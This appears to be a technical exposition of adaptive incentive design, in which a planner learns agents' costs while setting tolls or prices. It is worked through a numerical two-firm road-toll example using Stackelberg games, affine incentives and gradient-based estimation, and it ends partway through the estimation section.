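# Adaptive incentive design: setting incentives while learning how strategic agents respond

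## What the planner knows, controls and wants

In adaptive incentive design, a planner uses payments, taxes or tolls to steer self-interested people or firms. The planner does not know what they want and has to learn it from how they react. The subject draws on control engineering and economics. Typical applications are electricity prices, road tolls, bonuses for ride-hailing drivers and payments for data.

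American utilities around 1980 had to supply as much power as their customers wanted, whenever they wanted it, mostly at prices that did not vary by the hour. On hot afternoons many customers ran air conditioners at once, and the utility had to start up generators that were cheap to own but expensive to run. Luh, Ho and Muralidharan (1982), in *Load Adaptive Pricing*, compared two remedies. Under peak-load pricing, the utility publishes a price for each period of the day and keeps those prices for many days, regardless of the weather. Under load adaptive pricing, it publishes a rule that sets each period's price from recent consumption and random events such as the weather. Control engineers call the first approach open-loop control, because prices are fixed in advance, and the second closed-loop control, or feedback, because prices respond to consumption.

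The utility in that paper knows the customer's "satisfaction function", the value in money that the customer puts on any pattern of consumption. It can therefore design a rule under which a self-interested customer consumes what is best for the two of them together. A real utility does not know this function. *A Perspective on Incentive Design* (Ratliff, Dong and colleagues, 2018) lists some of what it would need to find out: whether the customer works from home, whether someone in the house has a medical condition that calls for more heating, which appliances the household owns, and how much the customer cares about the environment. The meter shows none of this directly, only how much power the customer used at the prices the utility charged.

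### The problem in symbols

The utility is the planner and its customers are the agents. Agent i chooses an action x_i, such as its consumption at six in the evening, and x stands for the actions of all the agents. The planner sets payments v, one for each agent. It wants to minimize an objective f(x, v), which is difficult because it controls v but not x.

Each agent has a nominal cost l_i(x), which is its own cost before the planner does anything. The cost can depend on what the others do, as a driver's travel time depends on the other drivers. The planner then announces an incentive γ_i(x), a rule that turns actions into a charge (if positive) or a reward (if negative), and the agent minimizes the sum

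l_i(x) + γ_i(x).

In *Adaptive Incentive Design* (Ratliff and Fiez, 2018), the planner first minimizes f(x, v) as though it could choose both x and v. The result is the target, a pair (x^d, v^d) of desired actions and desired payments. The planner then looks for rules γ_i under which the agents voluntarily choose x^d and the payments at x^d equal v^d.

"Of their own accord" needs a definition, because what suits one agent depends on the others. The usual choice is the Nash equilibrium, a set of actions from which no agent can lower its cost by changing its own action alone. If the costs are smooth and the equilibrium does not lie at the edge of what the agents can do, a small change in an agent's own action must leave its total cost unchanged to first order:

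∂l_i/∂x_i + ∂γ_i/∂x_i = 0, for every agent i.

Nearly everything in the field depends on this equation. The planner knows the second term because it wrote the rule γ_i. When it sees the agents settle at some x, it can use the equation to find the first term at that x, which is the agent's otherwise private marginal nominal cost.

Economists call the planner's ignorance of the agents' preferences adverse selection, and they call the unknown parameters of an agent's cost the agent's type. The standard example is George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars, in which buyers cannot tell good cars from bad ones and the market can shut down even though both sides would gain from trading the good cars. Moral hazard is a separate problem that arises when the planner cannot see the agents' actions. An electricity utility that pays customers to use less has this problem too, because it can read their meters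 but does not know how much they would have used without the payment. Most work on adaptive incentives assumes that actions are visible and deals only with adverse selection. This assumption is a real restriction for the utility, but less so for a toll road, where cameras can record who drives on it.

### Two agents on one road

A small example makes these definitions concrete. Two haulage firms share a road, and x_i is the number of trips firm i makes, in hundreds a day. Its nominal cost is

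l_i(x) = x_i^2 + x_1 x_2 - c_i x_i.

The first term is the firm's own rising cost of running more lorries. The second is congestion, which grows with the traffic of both firms, and the third is what the trips earn. Let c = (4, 5), so that trips are worth more to firm 2. The planner is the road authority, which knows the form of the cost but not the two numbers in c.

With no toll, each firm sets its own marginal cost to zero:

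2x_1 + x_2 = 4
x_1 + 2x_2 = 5.

The first equation gives x_2 = 4 - 2x_1. Substituting this into the second gives 8 - 3x_1 = 5, so x_1 = 1 and x_2 = 2. Firm 1's cost is then 1 + 2 - 4 = -1 and firm 2's is 4 + 2 - 10 = -4, so both make money.

This is the only equilibrium. If there were several, and the planner could not predict which one the firms would choose, it could learn little from the one it observed. *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) uses a condition called diagonal strict convexity, which is enough to guarantee a single equilibrium. The condition applies to the square matrix that shows how each agent's marginal cost changes with each action. It holds if the rows can be multiplied by positive weights so that the symmetric part of the resulting matrix is positive definite at every x. For the two firms, the rows are (2, 1) and (1,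 2). This matrix is symmetric and has eigenvalues 1 and 3, so the condition holds without weighting. Informally, each firm's own trips affect its marginal cost more than the other firm's trips do.

If the authority does not know only c, it can compute it from one quiet day. It sees (1, 2), so c_1 = 2 + 2 = 4 and c_2 = 1 + 4 = 5. The task becomes difficult when the authority also does not know how strongly the firms get in each other's way, sees the traffic only with errors, or observes the firms before they have settled.

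### Announce, observe, revise

In all those cases, the planner responds by repeating the process. Ting (1984), in *Adaptive Incentive Controls for Stackelberg Games with Unknown Cost Functionals*, a master's thesis at the University of Illinois, describes this loop for one planner and one agent. The planner announces a rule based on its current estimate of the agent's cost. The agent, knowing the rule, picks the action that minimizes its cost under that rule, and the payment follows. The planner then compares the action with the one it wanted, corrects its estimate, and announces a new rule.

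Ting's worked example is a government regulating a monopoly. The firm sells 130 units at $255 each and has a constant cost of $60 a unit. The government wants it to produce 260 units, as a competitive industry would, and offers a subsidy that depends on output. The right subsidy depends on how steeply the price falls as output rises, which the government does not know. The government starts by guessing that the price falls by $0.65 per extra unit, but the true value is $1.50. In a simulation with a little noise, the estimate reached the true value in about twenty rounds, and output reached the government's target.

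The simulation shows that the loop works, but the example is somewhat too easy, because the government could have calculated the unknown slope A before the first round from the figures Ting gives it. A monopolist that maximizes profit produces until the revenue from one more unit equals the cost of producing it, which here means 255 - 130A = 60, so A = 1.5.

Ting's thesis proves that the estimates converge to the true values for an agent with a single action. For an agent with two actions, it offers only simulations. In these, some of the estimated parameters settled far from their true values, but the incentive computed from them was still correct. A planner can therefore get the behaviour it wants even when its estimates of the agents' parameters are wrong. Whether that is good enough depends on whether the planner will later want different behaviour from the same agents.

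Because of this loop, the planner's incentives also determine how informative and how biased its data are, as Vasileiou and colleagues point out. An older literature in economics studies how to recover preferences from observed choices, and a later one on inverse games does the same for several agents at once. Both usually take the observations as given.

The two-firm example shows why. Suppose the authority is weighing two descriptions of firm 1. In the true one, firm 1's marginal cost is 2x_1 + x_2 - 4. In the other, the second firm's lorries do not affect firm 1's marginal cost, which is 4x_1 - 4. Both expressions are zero at (1, 2), so a thousand toll-free days, each producing the observation (1, 2), would fit both descriptions perfectly.

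Suppose the authority now charges only firm 2 a toll of 1.5 per unit of x_2. The second equation becomes x_1 + 2x_2 = 3.5, and the firms move to (1.5, 1). Firm 1 changed its behaviour even though it faced no toll. The second description rules this out, so one day with a toll is enough to reject it, although a thousand days without a toll would not be.

But a higher toll does not always give the planner more information, because the number of trips cannot fall below zero. A toll of 3 on firm 2 takes it off the road and leaves the firms at (2, 0), and so does a toll of 4 or 10. In that region the equation for firm 2 no longer holds, and the planner learns from its response only that the toll was high enough to stop its trips. Vasileiou and colleagues build an estimator that leaves such responses out.

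If the firms' costs vary randomly from day to day, the same disturbance that shifts a firm's marginal cost also shifts the traffic the authority observes. Ordinary least squares then gives biased estimates, no matter how many days of data the authority has.

The planner uses each incentive both to get good behaviour now and to learn how agents respond so that it can set better incentives later. The incentive that is best for one purpose is often poor for the other.

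### Where the ideas come from

Control engineers approached this problem through Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits first and a follower responds. *Information Structure, Stackelberg Games, and Incentive Controllability* (Ho, Luh and Muralidharan, 1981) studies a variant in which the leader announces first but acts second, so it can announce a rule that makes its action depend on the follower's. This variant is now called a reverse Stackelberg game. *Reverse Stackelberg games, Part I* (Groot, De Schutter and Hellendoorn, 2012) gives road tolls and electricity prices as natural applications.

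This change in timing often lets the leader get the follower to act exactly as it would if it shared the leader's goal. The crude way is to threaten a severe penalty for any action but the desired one. Ho and colleagues objected that the follower has no reason to believe such a threat if carrying it out would also hurt the leader. They studied when the leader can instead use a gentler rule, in which its response changes in proportion to the follower's deviation from the desired action. They called the existence of such a rule linear incentive controllability. Zheng and Basar (1982), in *Existence and derivation of optimal affine incentive schemes for Stackelberg games*, studied the same question for affine rules, which have a fixed part and a part proportional to the action.

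A control engineer would call such a rule feedback, and *A control-theoretic view on incentives* (Luh, Olsder and Ho, 1982) takes this view. The planner is the controller and the agent is the system it controls, except that the agent has its own aims.

In most of this early work, the leader knew the follower's costs. Ting dropped that assumption by borrowing the principle of certainty equivalence from adaptive control, where engineers had long built regulators that estimate a system's properties while running it. Under this principle, the leader computes at each stage the incentive that would be right if the current estimate were true. This is convenient but slightly risky, because it ignores how uncertain the estimate is.

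Economists had meanwhile approached the same ignorance from another side. In mechanism design, as Ratliff and colleagues describe it, the planner does not know an agent's type θ but starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the types the agent might have. It then offers a menu of contracts, one for each type, each naming an action x(θ) and a payment v(θ). In terms of costs, it chooses the menu so that

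l(x(θ); θ) + v(θ) ≤ l(x(θ'); θ) + v(θ') for all types θ and θ'.

Incentive compatibility means that an agent of type θ does best by picking the contract meant for it. Individual rationality means that every type does at least as well by taking part as by refusing. Among the menus of contracts that satisfy both conditions, the planner chooses the one with the best expected result under its prior.

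The two schools were never wholly separate. The 1981 paper by Ho and colleagues includes an example in which a company's headquarters must divide resources between two divisions. Each division alone knows its own circumstances and would otherwise gain by misstating them. Headquarters pays each division a bonus that makes its total return rise and fall with the whole company's payoff, so misreporting lowers the division's own return. This is mechanism design in the economists' sense, and the paper credits work by Groves and Loeb on incentives in firms.

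A static mechanism of this kind induces honest behaviour in its single round, which no adaptive scheme can guarantee, but it relies on a prior over the agents' types. If the prior is wrong, the agents will still choose the contracts meant for them, but the planner will have optimized those contracts for the wrong distribution of types. The number of conditions also grows quickly, since m types require m(m - 1) comparisons, or 90 for ten types. The Spence–Mirrlees condition, an extra assumption about how preferences vary with type, reduces this to 2(m - 1), or 18. The classical mechanism also makes no provision for learning from repeated interactions with the same agents.

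Adaptive design, by contrast, doesn't need a probability distribution over types, but it requires repeated interaction with the agents, usually some knowledge of the form of their costs, and responses that reflect their real preferences while the planner is still learning.

Adaptive incentive design also draws on the theory of learning in games, which covers how agents might reach an equilibrium. At a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its action alone, but the definition doesn't specify how agents get there. In simple models of this process, each agent plays the best response to what the others did last time or to their average behaviour so far (fictitious play), or takes a small step in the direction that lowers its own cost (gradient play).

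Ratliff and Fiez brought these strands together in a 2018 preprint that later appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control*. Their planner faces several competing agents and knows the form of each agent's cost but not the weights in it. In every round it uses the latest response to update its estimate of the weights, then computes new incentives. They took the problem of adverse selection and the aim of incentive compatibility from economics, but weakened the aim so that the planner achieves it only approximately or in the long run. Their convergence proofs draw on adaptive control and online learning. They also took a second version of the agents from the study of learning in games, in which agents follow a simple updating rule instead of playing the equilibrium at once.

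The planner can identify the weights only if the responses keep varying enough, a condition known in adaptive control as persistence of excitation. The 2018 review, which shares two authors with the preprint, calls this condition very difficult to verify.

### Choices that separate the methods

Methods since then differ first in whether they estimate the agents' preferences. With estimates, the planner can compute the incentive for a new target without starting over, and it may learn something about why the agents behave as they do. But the estimates depend on the planner assuming the right form for the agents' costs. In *Adaptive Incentive Design for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards* (Ma et al., 2025), the planner does not estimate preferences. It faces a follower who makes a sequence of decisions, and it improves its incentive step by step from the follower's observed best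 responses. This may well be sufficient for a road authority with one fixed target.

The assumption about how agents respond matters at least as much, and it is easy to get wrong. Suppose the two firms start with no lorries on the road, and each morning each firm chooses its best response to the other's traffic the day before. Firm 1 then sets x_1 = (4 - x_2)/2 and firm 2 sets x_2 = (5 - x_1)/2. On successive days the authority sees (2, 2.5), (0.75, 1.5), (1.25, 2.125) and (0.9375, 1.875). Traffic is approaching the equilibrium (1, 2), and its distance from that point falls to a quarter every two days. But an authority that took the second day's traffic for an equilibrium would compute c_1 = 1.5 + 1.5 = 3 and c_2 = 0.75 + 3 = 3.75 instead of the true values, 4 and 5. It would then set tolls as if the firms valued their trips a quarter less than they do.

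Agents may also be unsure of their own preferences. In *Incentive Design for Adaptive Agents*, Kung (2011) gives the example of someone new to recycling who finds it a nuisance to work out which bin to use. A small payment per bottle gets them to try, the effort falls with practice, and they may eventually keep recycling without payment. The planner then has no fixed cost function to estimate, because the incentive changes the agent's costs.

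Finally, most of the methods assume myopic agents, who respond to today's incentive without considering what the planner will infer from their response. This seems reasonable for thousands of drivers, each a tiny part of the traffic, but much less so for two haulage firms that know the authority is watching them to decide next month's toll. In electricity programmes that pay customers for using less than their usual amount, some customers have raised that amount by using more just before the payments began.

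## Choosing a target and an incentive when the agents' costs are known

This section assumes that the road authority knows both firms' costs completely, including c = (4, 5). It can therefore calculate the right incentive directly. Adaptive methods are meant to reach the same incentive from less information, so the full-information incentive is the benchmark for what follows.

The planner first picks its target, written (x^d, v^d) above, and then looks for a rule that achieves it. From here on, x* stands for the desired actions and u* for the desired payments.

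Say that a bridge on the road can safely carry 200 lorries a day. The authority wants to divide that capacity equally, and it wants no money to change hands once the firms comply. One objective that expresses this is

f(x, v) = (x_1 - 1)^2 + (x_2 - 1)^2 + v_1^2 + v_2^2,

which is smallest at x* = (1, 1) and u* = (0, 0). Without tolls the firms choose (1, 2). The authority therefore has to get firm 2 to halve its trips, and it also has to stop firm 1 from filling the space that firm 2 leaves.

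### Why commit to a rule

Groot and colleagues use a small example to show what the leader of a reverse Stackelberg game gains by announcing a rule instead of a single action. The leader picks a number a and the follower picks a number b. The leader's cost is (b - 5)^2 + a^2, so it wants a = 0 and b = 5. The follower's cost is a^2 + b^2 - ab.

If the leader commits to a = 0, the follower picks b = 0 and the leader's cost is 25. The leader's best fixed action is a = 2, to which the follower responds with b = 1, and the leader's cost is 20. If the leader instead announces the rule a = 2b - 10, the follower's cost becomes 3b^2 - 30b + 100, which is smallest at b = 5. The rule then gives a = 0, and the leader's cost is zero.

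The rule works because the follower can no longer treat a as fixed. Whenever it changes b, it also changes a by twice as much. The follower is worse off under the rule, where its cost is 25, than when the leader commits to a = 2, where its cost is only 3. The example doesn't give the follower the option of refusing to take part.

The contrast is even greater with payments, where a single number is a flat fee. If the authority charges firm 2 a flat 3 a day, the fee adds a constant to the firm's cost but doesn't change its marginal cost, so the firms still choose (1, 2) as long as both stay in business. The authority can influence the number of trips only through how the charge varies with them.

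Finding the best rule directly is hard because the leader has to search over functions and solve the follower's problem for each one. Groot, De Schutter and Hellendoorn (2016) proved in *Optimal Affine Leader Functions in Reverse Stackelberg Games* that the general problem is at least strongly NP-hard even with one follower, so nobody expects an efficient method that always solves it. They showed this by noting that the ordinary Stackelberg game is already strongly NP-hard and is a special case of the reverse game, since a leader who commits to a number is using a constant rule.

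Choosing the target first avoids this search and leaves a simpler geometric problem. The leader's rule is a curve through the target in the space of actions and payments, and the follower will choose the target if every other point on the curve is worse for the follower. When firm 2 makes 100 trips, the points that are at least as good for firm 1 as the target are those on or below the parabola v = 3x_1 - x_1^2 - 2. The line v = x_1 - 1 touches the parabola at x_1 = 1 and lies above it everywhere else, so a toll that follows this line makes 100 trips firm 1's best choice.

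A straight line may not be enough if the follower's cost dips, rises and dips again, because a line through a target between the two dips may also pass through points the follower prefers to the target. The leader's action must also affect the follower's payoff. In one numerical example, Ho and colleagues set a coefficient to zero, which removes the leader's action from the follower's payoff and leaves the leader with no influence. Payments always meet this second condition, because each unit of money adds exactly one unit to the agent's cost.

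### The affine incentive

At the target, the marginal charge has to cancel the agent's marginal nominal cost, and the charge itself has to equal u_i*. The simplest rule that does both is a straight line:

γ_i(x_i) = p_i (x_i - x_i*) + u_i*, where p_i = -∂l_i/∂x_i at x*.

At (1, 1), firm 1's marginal nominal cost is 2 + 1 - 4 = -1 and firm 2's is 1 + 2 - 5 = -2. Both firms would like to run more lorries, and firm 2 would gain more by it. The slopes are therefore p = (1, 2). To check them, add each slope to the firm's marginal cost and set the sum to zero:

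2x_1 + x_2 = 3
x_1 + 2x_2 = 3.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives x_1 = x_2, so both equal 1.

The authority knew each firm's whole cost function, but to do this it needed only the firm's marginal cost at a single point. Needing so little will matter once it has to estimate the costs.

The slopes determine how many trips the firms make, and the constants u_i* determine how much money moves when they make them. The authority can change u* freely without affecting traffic, provided both firms stay on the road:

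| Payments at the target (firm 1, firm 2) | Trips | Firms' costs after payment | Authority's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| no incentive | (1, 2) | (-1, -4) | 0 |
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (-2, -3) | 0 |
| (1, 2) | (1, 1) | (-1, -1) | 3 |
| (1, -1) | (1, 1) | (-1, -4) | 0 |

With payments of (1, 2), the rules reduce to x_1 and 2x_2, which are tolls with no fixed part. With (0, 0), a firm pays for trips above 100 a day and receives money for staying below 100. With (1, -1), each firm is exactly as well off as before the authority intervened.

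Ho and colleagues use the same division in an electricity tariff. Their utility wants to sell exactly its capacity, so it sets the unit price equal to what one more unit is worth to the customer at that level of consumption. A regulator limits the utility's profit per unit sold, and the utility sets a fixed charge so that the total bill brings its profit to that limit. Because the tariff must rise with consumption, it cannot get the customer to use more electricity than they would if it were free. The scheme therefore works only if the customer would use at least the full capacity at no charge.

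The slopes (1, 2) make (1, 1) an equilibrium, but the authority also needs it to be the only one. This is where diagonal strict convexity, the condition on the matrix of marginal-cost changes described earlier, is useful. Write g_i(x) for agent i's marginal cost and r_i for the positive weight on its row. The condition implies that for any two different sets of actions x and y,

Σ r_i (x_i - y_i)(g_i(x) - g_i(y)) > 0.

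Now suppose that x and y were two different equilibria. At x, agent i cannot gain by moving towards y_i, so g_i(x)(y_i - x_i) ≥ 0. At y, it cannot gain by moving towards x_i, so g_i(y)(x_i - y_i) ≥ 0. Adding the two inequalities, multiplying by r_i and summing over the agents shows that the sum above is at most zero, which is a contradiction. For the two firms, with d = x - y and equal weights, the sum is d_1^2 + d_2^2 + (d_1 + d_2)^2, which is positive unless x = y.

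The affine incentive adds the constant p_i to g_i, and p_i cancels in the difference g_i(x) - g_i(y). So if the condition holds before the planner intervenes, it still holds afterwards, whatever slopes the planner picks.

Vasileiou and colleagues prove that the affine rule is also optimal among smooth incentives that depend only on the agent's own action and are convex in it, meaning that the marginal charge never falls as the action rises. If the nominal costs satisfy diagonal strict convexity, the affine rule gives the smallest γ_i at every action among all such incentives that achieve the target. The proof uses only the fact that a convex function never lies below its tangents. Every such incentive that achieves the target has the value u_i* and the slope p_i there, so they all share the same tangent at the target, which is the affine rule.

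"Smallest" here means the lowest net charge, which is good for the agents but not necessarily for the planner. For firm 1, the affine rule x_1 - 1 and the curved rule (x_1 - 1) + (x_1 - 1)^2 both collect nothing at 100 trips. At 200 trips, the authority collects 1 under the affine rule and 2 under the curved one. If the firm makes no trips, the authority pays it 1 under the affine rule and nothing under the curved one. An authority with little money might well prefer the curved rule in case the firms miss the target.

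The curved rule also keeps traffic closer to the target when the authority has made a mistake. If c_1 is really 4.6, the firms end up at (1.4, 0.8) with affine incentives, but at (1.16, 0.96) if the authority adds (x_i - 1)^2 to each firm's incentive. *Reverse Stackelberg Games, Part II* (Groot, De Schutter and Hellendoorn, 2012) describes work from the 1980s by Cansever and Basar that picks, among the rules that reach the target, the one least sensitive to errors in the follower's assumed cost. The affine rule is the easiest to compute and explain, but it isn't necessarily optimal in every sense a planner cares about.

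### Curved rules and stability

Ratliff and Fiez use a more general construction. Their planner starts from a list of s fixed functions ψ_1, ..., ψ_s and gives each agent a weighted sum of them:

γ_i(x) = α_i1 ψ_1(x) + ... + α_is ψ_s(x).

What the planner needs at the target is then a pair of linear equations in the weights for each agent:

Σ_j α_ij ∂ψ_j/∂x_i = -∂l_i/∂x_i at x*
Σ_j α_ij ψ_j(x*) = u_i*.

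The first equation makes the agent's marginal cost zero at x*, and the second sets the payment. A solution exists for every possible right-hand side if the 2 × s matrix of coefficients has rank 2, meaning that neither row is a multiple of the other. The functions 1 and x_i satisfy this condition and produce the affine rule. The function x_i alone doesn't, because a plain toll has only one adjustable number. Once the authority sets firm 1's slope at 1, the firm's payment at the target is also fixed at 1, and the authority can't choose it separately.

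With the functions x_1 and x_1^2 the rank is again 2, and for u_1* = 0 the equations give x_1^2 - x_1, the curved rule above. For u_1* = 2.5 they give 4x_1 - 1.5x_1^2, which has the right slope and the right payment at x_1 = 1 but fails. With firm 2 at 100 trips, firm 1's total cost is x_1 - 0.5x_1^2, which is highest at the target, so the firm will move away from it in either direction.

The planner therefore also has to check the second-order condition

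∂²l_i/∂x_i² + ∂²γ_i/∂x_i² > 0 at x*,

so that x_i* is a minimum of the agent's cost. Ratliff and Fiez require this sum to exceed a small positive number and choose the weights that come closest to solving the two equations. In the failed example, the simplest cure is to add a constant to the list of functions, so that the planner no longer has to bend the rule to collect the money.

The second-order condition looks at one agent at a time and holds the others still, so it can hold for every agent even when the agents together drift away from the target. Suppose congestion were three times as strong, so that the firms' costs were x_i^2 + 3x_1 x_2 - c_i x_i. The affine slopes for (1, 1) are now (-1, 0), and each firm's second derivative is still 2. If traffic is at (1.1, 0.9), firm 1's marginal cost including the incentive is -0.1 and firm 2's is 0.1, so firm 1 adds lorries and firm 2 withdraws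 some. Under gradient play they keep moving away from (1, 1) until only one firm uses the road. Both (2.5, 0) and (0, 2.5) are equilibria. The authority's target is also an equilibrium, but the firms would reach it only by starting in exactly the right place.

To rule this out, Ratliff and Fiez add a constraint on the whole matrix of second derivatives, which has one row for each agent and includes the incentives. If this matrix is positive definite at x*, gradient play that starts near the target converges to it. In the example, the rows are (2, 3) and (3, 2) and the eigenvalues are 5 and -1, so the matrix violates the constraint. Adding (x_i - 1)^2 to each incentive changes the rows to (4, 3) and (3, 4) and the eigenvalues to 7 and 1, so the equilibrium becomes stable. The planner can search for suitable weights with semidefinite programming, a type of convex optimization.

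The affine rule is inadequate in this example. This doesn't contradict the optimality result, which assumes diagonal strict convexity, because that condition fails when congestion is this strong. A planner should check the condition before using the rule.

Ratliff and Fiez's constraint applies only at the target, whereas diagonal strict convexity has to hold at every x. Their constraint rules out other equilibria close to the target, but there may be some further away. The two firms' matrix is the same everywhere, so with the added curvature they have only one equilibrium. In general, the agents may settle somewhere the planner did not intend. A later section describes a game between oscillators in which this can happen because smaller incentives leave two equilibria.

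### Targets the planner cannot reach

Vasileiou and colleagues state that the exact optimum is "always achievable", because payments can reshape the agents' costs as needed. This is true in their model, since a slope that cancels the marginal nominal cost always exists and diagonal strict convexity ensures uniqueness. But the model puts no limit on the size or form of the payments, and agents cannot leave, so its planner has more freedom than real planners usually do. In their 2012 survey, Groot and colleagues noted that most results on incentives of this kind included only trivial constraints, and that few people had studied what a leader should do when it cannot reach its optimum.

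Vasileiou and colleagues assume that the target lies away from the edge of what the agents can do. Many natural targets lie on the edge, but the assumption matters less than it seems, because those targets are easier to reach than ones in the middle. For example, an authority that wanted to minimize the sum of the two firms' nominal costs, (x_1 + x_2)^2 - 4x_1 - 5x_2, would choose (0, 2.5), giving the whole road to firm 2, which earns more per trip. Firm 1 stays off the road as long as its marginal cost at the target is at least zero, so any slope of 1.5 or more in its toll is enough, and firm 2 needs no toll. However, the authority learns little from a firm that stays off the road. The same problem arose with high tolls on firm 2.

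Rules about the payments are a more serious obstacle. Ratliff and colleagues point out that regulation may prescribe the structure of an electricity company's incentives or cap their value. If the law limited the road toll to 1.5 per hundred trips, no pair of tolls would produce (1, 1), because firm 2's toll must have a slope of 2.

The law might also require the authority to charge every firm the same price per trip. With a common slope p the equilibrium is

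x_1 = 1 - p/3, x_2 = 2 - p/3,

as long as both firms stay on the road. Firm 2 always makes 100 trips more than firm 1. The authority can still protect the bridge, since p = 1.5 gives (0.5, 1.5) and a total of 200 trips, but it cannot divide them equally. By another measure this is actually the better outcome. The firms' nominal costs add up to -5.5, compared with -5 at (1, 1), because more of the capacity goes to the firm that values it more.

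The authority could avoid the equal-price requirement with a common, kinked schedule. Suppose every firm's first 100 trips are free and each further hundred costs 2 or more. At (1, 1) both firms would gain from extra trips if those were free, but not at a price of 2, so both stop at 100. This works here because the two targets are the same. The schedule also resembles a quota more than a price, and the authority would see the same response from firms with many different values of c.

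A planner can go further and use a rule with a jump, such as no charge at the target and a large fine anywhere else. *Inverse Stackelberg Solutions for Games with Many Followers* (2014) treats such discontinuous punishment rules as the main tool when an affine rule does not make sense for the agents' actions. For example, a choice between two routes cannot be adjusted by a small amount. The weakness of these rules is that they can impose a large penalty on an agent who makes a small mistake, or whose circumstances the planner has misjudged.

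Money and the freedom to leave limit the planner in a different way, because each may be harmless alone and the two together can put a target out of reach. Let b_i be the cost that agent i would have outside the scheme. Individual rationality then requires

l_i(x*) + u_i* ≤ b_i.

Groot and colleagues observe in the first part of their survey that this condition does not appear directly in the control engineers' version of the problem. Summing over the agents shows that the planner can collect at most Σ (b_i - l_i(x*)) at the target.

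Suppose the authority has promised that neither firm will be worse off than it was before the tolls, so b = (-1, -4). At (1, 1) the nominal costs are (-2, -3), so the authority can collect at most 1 from firm 1 and -1 from firm 2, or zero in total (the last row of the table). It can therefore keep its promise and just balance its budget. Suppose engineers then find that the bridge can carry only 100 lorries a day, and the authority moves the target to (0.5, 0.5). The nominal costs become (-1.5, -2), and the authority must pay the firms at least 1.5 a day in total to keep its promise. The slopes that produce (0.5, 0.5) still exist, but the authority cannot use them and keep its promise without outside money.

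When the planner knows the costs, it can handle all of these limits in the first step by picking the best target that satisfies its constraints. It then computes the incentive as before. The claim that the optimum is always reachable therefore holds for the constrained optimum, which may be much worse than the unconstrained one.

This remedy depends on information that the agents' ordinary behaviour does not reveal. Suppose firm 2 pays rent of 2 a day for a depot and could avoid the rent by closing. The rent doesn't change its marginal cost, so while it operates it responds to every toll as it would without the rent. But under the plain tolls x_1 and 2x_2, its total cost at (1, 1) is 1 instead of -1, and it would do better to shut down. An authority that had learned both firms' marginal costs perfectly would set the right slopes but could not predict the shutdown from those costs.

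## Estimating the agents' costs while changing the incentives

The road authority still wants 100 trips a day from each firm, with no payments either way once the firms comply, but it no longer knows what trips are worth to them. It therefore can't compute the toll slopes (1, 2) directly and has to work them out from the traffic, which changes whenever the tolls do.

Ratliff and Fiez use the same loop as Ting, but with several agents. Each agent's action then also depends on what the others do, which the planner has to account for when interpreting a response.

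### One equation from each response

The planner assumes that agent i's nominal cost is a weighted sum of functions φ_1, ..., φ_m:

l_i(x) = θ_i1 φ_1(x) + ... + θ_im φ_m(x).

It knows the functions but not the weights θ_i. For the two firms, the functions are squares and products of the numbers of trips, so firm 2's marginal nominal cost has the form

a x_2 + b x_1 - c,

where the true values are a = 2, b = 1 and c = 5.

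At an equilibrium away from the edge, an agent's marginal nominal cost equals minus the marginal incentive, which the planner knows. Let y_i be minus the marginal incentive, and let ξ_i be the list of derivatives ∂φ_j/∂x_i at the observed actions. Then

ξ_i · θ_i = y_i,

where the dot means multiplying each derivative by its weight and adding up the results. Only the weights are unknown, and the equation is linear in them even when the functions φ are curved. Each response therefore gives the planner one linear equation per agent.

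The second-order condition adds an inequality in the weights, because the second derivative of an agent's total cost can't be negative at an observed equilibrium. Ratliff and Fiez add one such inequality per agent each round. The set of weights the planner considers possible never grows, and it always contains the true weights.

The equation can fail when an agent's action is at a limit of its feasible range. *Data-Driven Estimation in Equilibrium using Inverse Optimization* (Bertsimas, Gupta and Paschalidis, 2013) handles this case with a variational inequality, which requires only that no feasible change in an agent's action lowers its cost to first order. Suppose a toll of 3 keeps firm 1 off the road while firm 2 makes 250 trips. Firm 1's marginal cost including the toll is 2.5 - c_1 + 3, which can't be negative, or firm 1 could lower its cost by making trips. So the authority learns only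 that c_1 is at most 5.5.

### Correcting the estimate

Before using a new response, the planner checks how well its current weights predicted y_i. Ratliff and Fiez measure the error with the loss

(1/2)(y_i - ξ_i · θ_i)^2

and move the weights a short way in the direction that reduces it:

new θ_i = θ_i + η (y_i - ξ_i · θ_i) ξ_i.

The number η is the step size. If the new weights violate any of the inequalities, the planner replaces them with the nearest weights that satisfy every inequality, making the update a projected gradient step. The planner then puts the new weights into the linear equations from the previous section and solves for the next incentive.

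The general form of the update is mirror descent, in which the planner balances reducing the loss against staying close to its old estimate. The planner can choose how to measure closeness. With ordinary squared distance, mirror descent is the projected gradient step. If the weights are positive and sum to one, an entropy-based distance is often better. The update then multiplies each weight by a factor instead of adding to it, so no weight can become negative. Ratliff and Fiez suggest that a distance suited to the set of possible weights may speed up convergence.

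Suppose first that the authority knows everything except c_2. It sets firm 1's slope at 1 and guesses that c_2 is 4. If c_2 were 4, firm 2's marginal nominal cost at the target would be 1 + 2 - 4 = -1, so the authority gives firm 2 a slope of 1 as well. The firms respond with about 67 and 167 trips. At those actions, the guess implies that firm 2's marginal nominal cost is 0.67 + 3.33 - 4 = 0, but it must be -1 because firm 2 faces a toll with a slope of 1. The guess is too low by 1. With a step size of 0.5, the authority corrects half of the error and guesses 4.5.

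| Guess of c_2 | Slope of firm 2's toll | Trips (firm 1, firm 2) | Firm 2's payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | (0.67, 1.67) | 0.67 |
| 4.5 | 1.5 | (0.83, 1.33) | 0.50 |
| 4.75 | 1.75 | (0.92, 1.17) | 0.29 |
| 4.875 | 1.875 | (0.96, 1.08) | 0.16 |

The error in the guess and the distance between the traffic and the target both halve every round. This is slower than necessary. With exact observations, the authority could solve x_1 + 2x_2 + p_2 = c_2 after the first round and get c_2 = 5, which is what a step size of 1 does. Small steps are useful only when the observations contain errors.

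Now suppose the authority knows none of firm 2's three coefficients. One response gives one equation, which isn't enough, so it tries three pairs of tolls:

| Toll slopes (firm 1, firm 2) | Trips (firm 1, firm 2) | Equation for firm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 2) | 2a + b - c = 0 |
| (1, 2) | (1, 1) | a + b - c = -2 |
| (3, 0) | (0, 2.5) | 2.5a - c = 0 |

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives a = 2. The third then gives c = 5, and the first gives b = 1.

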